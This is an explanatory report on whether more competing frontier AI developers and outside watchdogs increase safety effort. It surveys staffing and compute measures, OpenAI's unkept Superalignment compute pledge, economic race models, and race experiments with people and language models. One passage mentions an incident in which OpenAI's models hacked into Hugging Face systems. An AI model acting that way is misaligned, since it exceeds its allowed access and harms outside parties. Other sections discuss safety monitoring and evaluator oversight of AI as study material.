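# Do more rival developers and more independent watchdogs raise the safety effort behind frontier AI?

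## What safety effort is, and how rivals and watchdogs could change it

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, compete with them. Many of the people who build these models worry that later ones could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. The developers themselves largely decide how much work goes into preventing such outcomes.

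People disagree about what would make developers put more effort into safety. Some want several competing developers, with outsiders checking their work. Others think competition takes time and money away from safety, and that outsiders who need a developer's cooperation cannot check it properly. Industry leaders also disagree. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia expected companies to pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for regulation.

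Here, a watchdog is any person or body outside a developer's management that checks the developer's conduct. Watchdogs include regulators, journalists, rating projects, organisations that test models, and employees who report danger.

### Measuring safety effort

Safety effort means the staff, money, computing power and time a developer spends on understanding and reducing the dangers of its models, including the release delays it accepts. Outsiders can see only parts of this effort.

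One measure of safety effort is the number of staff who work on it. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the developers declined to supply numbers. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. xAI did not reply, and the other three called the estimate too low but did not give a better one. Anthropic objected that it spreads safety work across its teams. The objection is convenient but fair, because an engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully improves the product and perhaps its safety, and a head count has to either include or exclude that engineer.

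Papers are easier to count, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses them to check the common belief that Anthropic does the most for safety and Chinese developers the least. But developers choose what to publish, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that they rarely share work that improves their best models. If a developer publishes its safety research and keeps the rest secret, safety will make up a far larger share of its papers than of its work.

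Anthropic has reported that about 6% of the computing power, or "compute", it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that some safety research needs skilled people more than chips.

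Any such percentage depends on the total it is measured against. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. A safety budget of $480 million would therefore have been 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending, but 100% of its spending on final training runs. Some safety compute is also used for work other than research. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Watching a model for bad behaviour counts as safety effort, even though it may not teach anyone how to build a safer one.

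The public learns how long testers had with a model mainly when the testers disclose it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Delays are better evidence of safety effort than press releases because they are costly to the developer. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. But outsiders seldom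 know the original schedule, so a developer that is late for ordinary engineering reasons can call the delay a precaution.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Announcements are the most public sign of safety effort and probably the least reliable. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

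Ten months later Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of the six said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute arriving in the last year. These sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

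OpenAI could have argued that work elsewhere in the company counted towards the total, because it had promised the compute to the problem and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. It did not offer Kahn that defence or any other. In August 2024 Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", a category wide enough to include much routine product testing. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to 20%".

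Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised compute would have soon become a much smaller share of its total, because the promise covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 and OpenAI's supply was growing fast. Its capacity, measured in electrical power, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, which is under 7% of 0.6. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a rough tripling every year, and after one more year at that rate the same 0.04 gigawatts would be about 2%. If the promise meant 5% a year, the share would already have fallen below 2% by the end of 2024. These estimates are rough, since "secured" compute may have included chips still on order.

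A journalist and people who had worked with the team exposed the shortfall and the broken promise, but only after OpenAI had dissolved the team that needed the chips.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who favour more rivals or more watchdogs may be claiming that these produce more safety research, expose dangerous projects sooner, or lower the total risk of a catastrophe. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a new developer can hire 200 safety researchers but also push everyone to build dangerous models a year earlier, and an evaluator can find a serious flaw but have no power to stop the release.

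*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of one developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes a later catastrophe less likely. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not real-world measurements. They also assume that taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If a rival makes those capabilities arrive sooner, the extra safety research has to make up for the lost time before it lowers the risk at all.

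Total safety spending can also rise while its share of all spending falls. In an invented example, a lone developer spends 1,000 units a year, including 100 on safety. A rival then arrives, and both spend heavily to stay ahead of each other.

| | One developer | Each of two rivals | Both rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Safety spending | 100 | 90 | 180 |
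| Safety as a share | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Everything else | 900 | 1,410 | 2,820 |

Total safety research has risen by 80%, but those who fear a race can point out that each developer now does less than the first one did alone, while spending on everything else has more than tripled. If the rivals publish what they learn and it works on any model, the total of 180 is the figure that matters. If each has to find the flaws in its own models by itself, the 90 per developer is closer to the right figure, and if danger grows with capability, safety's falling share of spending matters too.

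AI companies' compute budgets are growing fast enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a company growing at OpenAI's rate doubled its safety compute every year, safety's share of the total would still fall by a third each year.

### How rivals and watchdogs could raise safety effort

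Customers are one source of pressure on developers. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants an agent that does not leak or delete them, and it can switch to a rival developer if there is one. The risk of losing customers gives developers a reason to prevent failures that hurt the buyer, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone.

Reputation can also motivate safety effort. In September 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting over the "safety crown", with governments as well as investors to convince. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish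 caution. Rating projects make it easier to compare developers on safety, though a bad grade only influences a developer that cares about it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade.

Rivals also compete for staff. Safety researchers who could work elsewhere can bargain for resources or leave. Some who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, arguing that a safety-minded company should be among the leaders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A researcher who changes employers adds to total safety effort only if the new employer provides more resources or the old one hires a replacement.

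Developers also imitate each other. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, records and unreleased models. Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI, which signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

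Running several research programmes at once gives some protection against everyone making the same mistake. OpenAI made this argument when it gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it wanted outside teams to test diverse assumptions in case today's main methods stop working on stronger models. Grants can buy much of this protection without another frontier developer.

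Rivals can also examine each other. They have the expertise and a motive to find faults, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. American competition law may limit such cooperation. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that fear of prosecution discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that a court could treat a joint pause in development as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

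### How they could lower it

The most obvious danger of rivalry is that developers will rush. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Felstead quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that even if one developer is careful, others can "cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up.

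Fear of losing the prize is a related pressure, and it grows when developers cannot see what their rivals are doing. In race models, the mathematical games that economists use to study this, the results depend on how much a developer expects to lose by coming second. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that it lost ground because of its 2026 pause and did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI was asking for common standards at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the setback, but its uncertainty is believable given how little developers publish.

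Watchdogs can weaken one another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one inspector has a 30% chance of catching a dangerous project. Three such inspectors working independently will catch it 66% of the time. But if each assumes the others are looking and eases off until its own chance is 10%, the three together will catch it only 27% of the time, less often than one inspector who doesn't count on anyone else. Extra inspectors also help less when they all rely on the same documents from the developer, because they can all miss whatever the documents omit.

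A developer may also choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to keep the developer as a client. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR, it acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free use of products still give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

### Numbers, closeness and proof

"More competition" can mean more developers or a tighter race, and the two can have different effects. Mathur reported Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A developer with a year's lead can spend six extra weeks on safety and stay in front, but one with a month's lead would lose first place. So a new rival far behind the leaders may add researchers and ideas while putting hardly any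 pressure on release dates, whereas two existing rivals can add a great deal of pressure by drawing level. The number of watchdogs can vary independently of both, since a country could have five developers and no inspectors.

A case counts as evidence only if it shows a change in what a developer did, such as how it assigned staff, how much compute it used, how long it tested a model or whether it held one back. The case must also link that change to a rival or a watchdog, and give reason to think it would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The 2026 delays show how hard this is to establish. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to a July incident in which its models hacked into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a startup, so the incident is a more likely cause than any competitor. Anthropic announced its own delay 12 days after OpenAI described those safeguards, and Amodei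 said that no incident had prompted it. The timing is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with a response to the criticism Anthropic was facing from the AI safety community, or with Amodei's campaign for new laws.

Better evidence would come from internal records of why a developer acted, or from a similar developer that faced no such pressure and did not change. Judging a watchdog's effect requires estimating what the developer would have found and disclosed without it, and how much later. Any estimate of a new rival's effect has to include the other developers, because a newcomer may work carefully itself and still make the others hurry.

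## What models and experiments say about adding another developer

In a race model, an economist writes down what each developer wants and can do, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. Solving the model again with more developers shows how existing developers would respond to a newcomer. The answer depends on the assumptions, so a race model can show when a fear about competition makes sense, but it can't measure the size of the effect at a real company.

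### Skill, corner-cutting and the winner's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes a race that many later models adapt or criticise. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus caution, wins. The winner's caution alone determines the risk to everyone, because its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

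Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and all n teams have chosen the same caution s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution by a small δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning, rather than losing to a rival, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains δse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has raised the chance of disaster by δ, an expected loss of δ/n. Teams stop lowering their caution when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

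Extra teams reduce caution here because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage it gets from cutting corners stays the same size. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 5 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 2 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
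|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team. With n teams and a skill range of μ, that lead averages μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams are dangerous in this version because they make the leader more likely to have a close rival.

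When teams know only their own skill, weak teams take risks with safety and strong ones don't need to. If skill matters a lot, adding teams can then reduce the danger, because at least one team in a group of five is usually strong enough to win without taking those risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this exception too narrow to rely on and recommended encouraging groups to merge.

Their most surprising result was that knowing more about skill usually made the race more dangerous, which would count against requiring developers to disclose their progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argued that this result depends on an extreme assumption. In the earlier game, the team with the slightest advantage is certain to win, so teams that discover they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners. Emery-Xu and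 colleagues added luck to the contest. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may then race harder if they find they are close, or compete less if they find they are far apart. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guaranteed victory.

In the version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's technology can also contribute to a disaster, and this raised the risk. Developers who are behind tend to cut more corners, and each side can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own. This version is closer to today's AI industry, where developers in second and third place also release powerful models.

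### Why two developers can be worse than ten

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which extra rivals can make developers more careful. Each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and so more likely to win, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. The loosest restrictions chosen by any developer set the chance of catastrophe for everyone, whoever wins. Each developer receives −1 if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise, it receives π if it wins and 0 if it loses, so π measures the value of winning relative to the loss from catastrophe. A second parameter, α, sets how much a technology's power affects its chance of winning. When α is near 0, all developers have about the same chance, and when it is very high, the most powerful technology almost certainly wins.

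A developer that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions without adding any danger, and doing so improves its odds. All the developers therefore end up equally loose. Now suppose that one of them loosens by a further 1%. Its chance of winning was 1/N and rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which the developer values at π per unit. On the other side, everyone's chance of survival falls by some percentage, which Polborn calls the survival elasticity, ε. The developer loses 1 + π/N with each unit of survival, because it suffers the catastrophe and also forfeits its share of the expected prize. Loosening stops paying when α(N − 1)π/N² is no larger than ε(1 + π/N). Dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives the condition

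α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε

The left side is the pressure toward recklessness. The figures below are calculated from this condition with α = 1 and do not appear in the paper. They convert the pressure into a chance of catastrophe using Polborn's example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Developers | Pressure, π = 0.5 | Chance of catastrophe, π = 0.5 | Pressure, π = 10 | Chance of catastrophe, π = 10 |
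|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 9% | 0.417 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.073 | 7% | 0.533 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 4% | 0.450 | 31% |

With the smaller prize, two developers are the worst case. A developer with nine rivals gains little from a small increase in power, because it will probably lose anyway. But, as Polborn notes, a catastrophe would be just as bad for it however many rivals it has. With the larger prize, a second effect partly cancels the first. Each of ten developers expects only a tenth of the prize, so each has less to lose if the world ends. Five developers are then worse than two. Two is the single worst number only if π is below 1, and at exactly 1 it ties with three.

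Polborn considers a π below 1 the normal case. A π of 1 means being willing to trade survival without the prize for a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that trade. But a company might have a large π if losing the race would ruin it or if its leaders think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, because either would make the gap between losing and catastrophe small. So a developer's beliefs about its competitors partly determine whether adding more rivals makes the race safer.

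Even in the favourable case, the first rival raises the pressure to loosen by more than later rivals reduce it. A lone developer gains nothing by loosening, so it faces no pressure. Adding one rival raises the pressure to 0.100, and adding eight more lowers it only to 0.043. Who the newcomer is also matters, because the equilibrium depends only on the developer that values the prize most. If a third developer with a π of 0.9 joins two with a π of 0.5, the pressure rises from 0.100 to 0.154. If the third developer cares less about winning than the other two, the pressure falls slightly, to 0.095. Its weaker interest in winning doesn't contribute to that fall, because in equilibrium it becomes as loose as the others.

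The decisiveness of the contest can outweigh the number of developers. Polborn gives an example in which the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss from catastrophe. With two developers, the formula gives a chance of catastrophe of about 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. With ten developers and an α of 30, the chance is still 21%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is also an equilibrium, because one developer's restraint protects nobody if every rival has dropped all restrictions.

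### More companies with smaller budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about having more developers. It studies companies that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If an industry with a fixed total of resources splits into more companies, they put more of that total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

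Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing companies is below a critical level. Beyond that level, AGI becomes so dangerous that achieving it has negative expected value for the company, yet the company still races. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

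Suppose, for illustration, that a company values winning safely at 1 and a catastrophe at −10, and that any AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Achieving AGI first is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, to the company. Letting a rival achieve it first is worth −2, because the company faces the same danger with no chance of winning. The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if it expects someone to, it does better by racing. *The Suicide Region* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes making developers liable for the damage. If a developer is liable for enough of it, waiting becomes worthwhile again.

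Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical size. Below it, extra resources make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. A likely reason is that each company expects to profit from AGI and spends part of the extra money on protecting that profit. When there are more companies than the critical size, they race only because others do, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing chips could therefore reduce safety when there are few developers and improve it when there are many. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

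The paper allows that a new developer could help if it were a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to be more careful. In Polborn's earlier model, a cautious entrant doesn't make its rivals more careful, because they respond only to the most eager developer.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what an extra developer takes from the others. In the earlier one, restrictions reduce a developer's power but cost it no money, so it can be as strict with nine rivals as with one. More rivals instead reduce its chance of profiting from recklessness. In the later paper, safety uses up resources, and each newcomer leaves less for everyone else. Companies in that paper also want to arrive early, whereas the earlier model does not include timing. Real newcomers fit neither model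 exactly, because they can bring new investors' money into the industry but also compete with existing developers for scarce chips and experienced researchers.

The effect of adding a developer also depends on whether a model assumes one shared source of danger or a separate one for each developer. In Polborn's earlier model there is one unknown limit on how loose anyone can safely be, so ten equally loose developers are no more dangerous than two. If each developer's AI could fail in its own way, ten would be far more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both cases. If the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of developers, adding more makes each of them race harder. If every newcomer brings its own danger, each developer may become more careful and put a smaller share of its compute into research,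 but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan also estimates the effect of racing, assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, as in the single-developer model. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would move at that speed. The results therefore can't be used to judge how severe the real race is.

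Gan's developers go faster than the common rule allows because they want the prize for arriving first and because each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, or 44% if development at full speed starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe. This suggests checking whether real rivals publish their capability research at once. In the model, developers that do so cannot get ahead of each other, and they slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan notes, so its effect would be smaller.

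### Rivals that can watch and respond

In most of these games, each developer chooses its caution or speed once, but real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that can adjust in this way could slow down together without government intervention, as several AI company leaders had proposed that September.

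At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the maximum speed of development. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger can increase as the gap widens. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, but both earn more if they advance equally.

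Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go some distance beyond the safe level but then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Tied firms stay at the safe level, or pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race even under pacing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long to be worth it.

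Firms can race or pace, meaning that they jointly hold back over time. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk from racing is low, and only pacing is when that risk is high. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms could then end up racing even though both would be better off pacing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can benefit both firms only if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. If the firms keep to the safe level, their profits grow by 5% a year. Pacing can then be better for both only if the danger from racing is equivalent to a disaster rate of at least 5% a year. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else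 would accept pacing at a lower disaster rate. Patience and faster safety research also favour pacing, but even safety research that moves almost as fast as development can't rule out a race.

High enough risk rules out racing. The firm in the lead will pause even when it knows its rival won't, because the most advanced technology in the world then stops advancing until the rival catches up.

Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to sustain. In another version of the model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, when new capabilities go into use. A firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so an inspector who could see those models would help the rivals as well as the public.

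This conclusion conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowing rivals' positions is dangerous, mostly because the two models treat timing differently. In a single-move game, a developer that learns a rival's position can see how much caution will set it back, but it can't use the information to reward or punish anyone. When firms can respond over time, each can pause on the understanding that the other will too, and the information helps maintain that understanding. Developers release new models every few months and adjust to one another, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game.

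But that game has only two firms, so it doesn't show what a third would do to an arrangement. A third firm might break it, or might be one more company with something to lose. Gan's model has three developers. When one slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow, provided the company slowing down can commit to it convincingly, which in practice would require someone able to check.

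### Competition over everyday faults

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the commercial pressure to prevent ordinary failures when one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents raise an agency's costs, and both the agency and the provider can pay for further training to prevent them.

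Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. But the provider may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one provider, so its results don't directly apply to adding a second frontier developer. They are still a reason to be careful with evidence from customers, because if businesses compete to stop their chatbots insulting people, total spending on safety rises, but the provider may still do too little of the work that only it can do on the underlying AI model.

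### What people do when they play the race

Equilibria describe what perfectly calculating players would do, so researchers have also had real people play. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported on a race that people played online in pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

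| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so the average was nine. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Anyone who won or shared the prize could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum would face a 30% chance.

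Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

The rules may help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 if no setback occurs. The risk of a setback is about 7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum, which makes the expected payoff about 103 and 99 respectively. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore very profitable at both levels, as long as the rival didn't do the same.

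The researchers chose the analyses that produced the paper's title findings after seeing these results. Those analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the fullest analysis, when players were level and the player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

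The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. This association was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe play by those further ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so these patterns don't show that one player's move caused the next.

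The experiment makes it plausible that carelessness can spread between rivals even when none of them especially likes risk. It can't show the effect of adding a rival, because every player had exactly one. Testing that would require some players to develop alone and others to face two or more rivals. Players also risked only their own small payments, whereas the greatest concern about AI is harm to people outside the company. And unlike AI companies, the online volunteers had no board, regulator or safety staff to answer to.

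### Language models in races of up to five

A follow-up in August 2026 came closer to testing the effect of the number of rivals, but its players were language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

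These differences are weak evidence of which developer, or even which model, is more careful. Pham and colleagues also added a sentence to the instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among the human players, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. If companies give such decisions to AI agents, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the competition.

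It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Larger models may do better, but a model can give a sensible-looking answer in every round without following the race.

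For races with three, four and five companies, Pham and colleagues used two OpenAI models in 180 races:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe play, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe play, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models played Unsafe most often with four companies, but the rules also changed with the number of players. When every company plays Safe, each one's payoff for the round is 1 with two companies, about 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. The instructions also get longer with each added company, and these runs had no matching two-player race for comparison. A model that plays Unsafe more often with four companies than with three may be reacting to the extra rival, the lower payoff for playing Safe or the longer instructions, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

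## Evidence from car inspection, credit ratings, pollution audits and nuclear plants

Researchers have measured what happened to safety or honesty when several older industries gained competitors or changed how their inspectors work. In car inspection and credit rating, the competing firms are the watchdogs, so those studies are relevant to adding outside evaluators for AI. Competition in nuclear power and car manufacturing is between the firms that watchdogs check, which is closer to adding another AI developer.

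### Inspection stations competing for drivers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Drivers choose the garage, but the state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages can therefore compete for drivers only by offering better service or an easier pass. Most garages also do repairs, which can bring in far more than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

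*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means roughly one more car passes for every 100 that should fail. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

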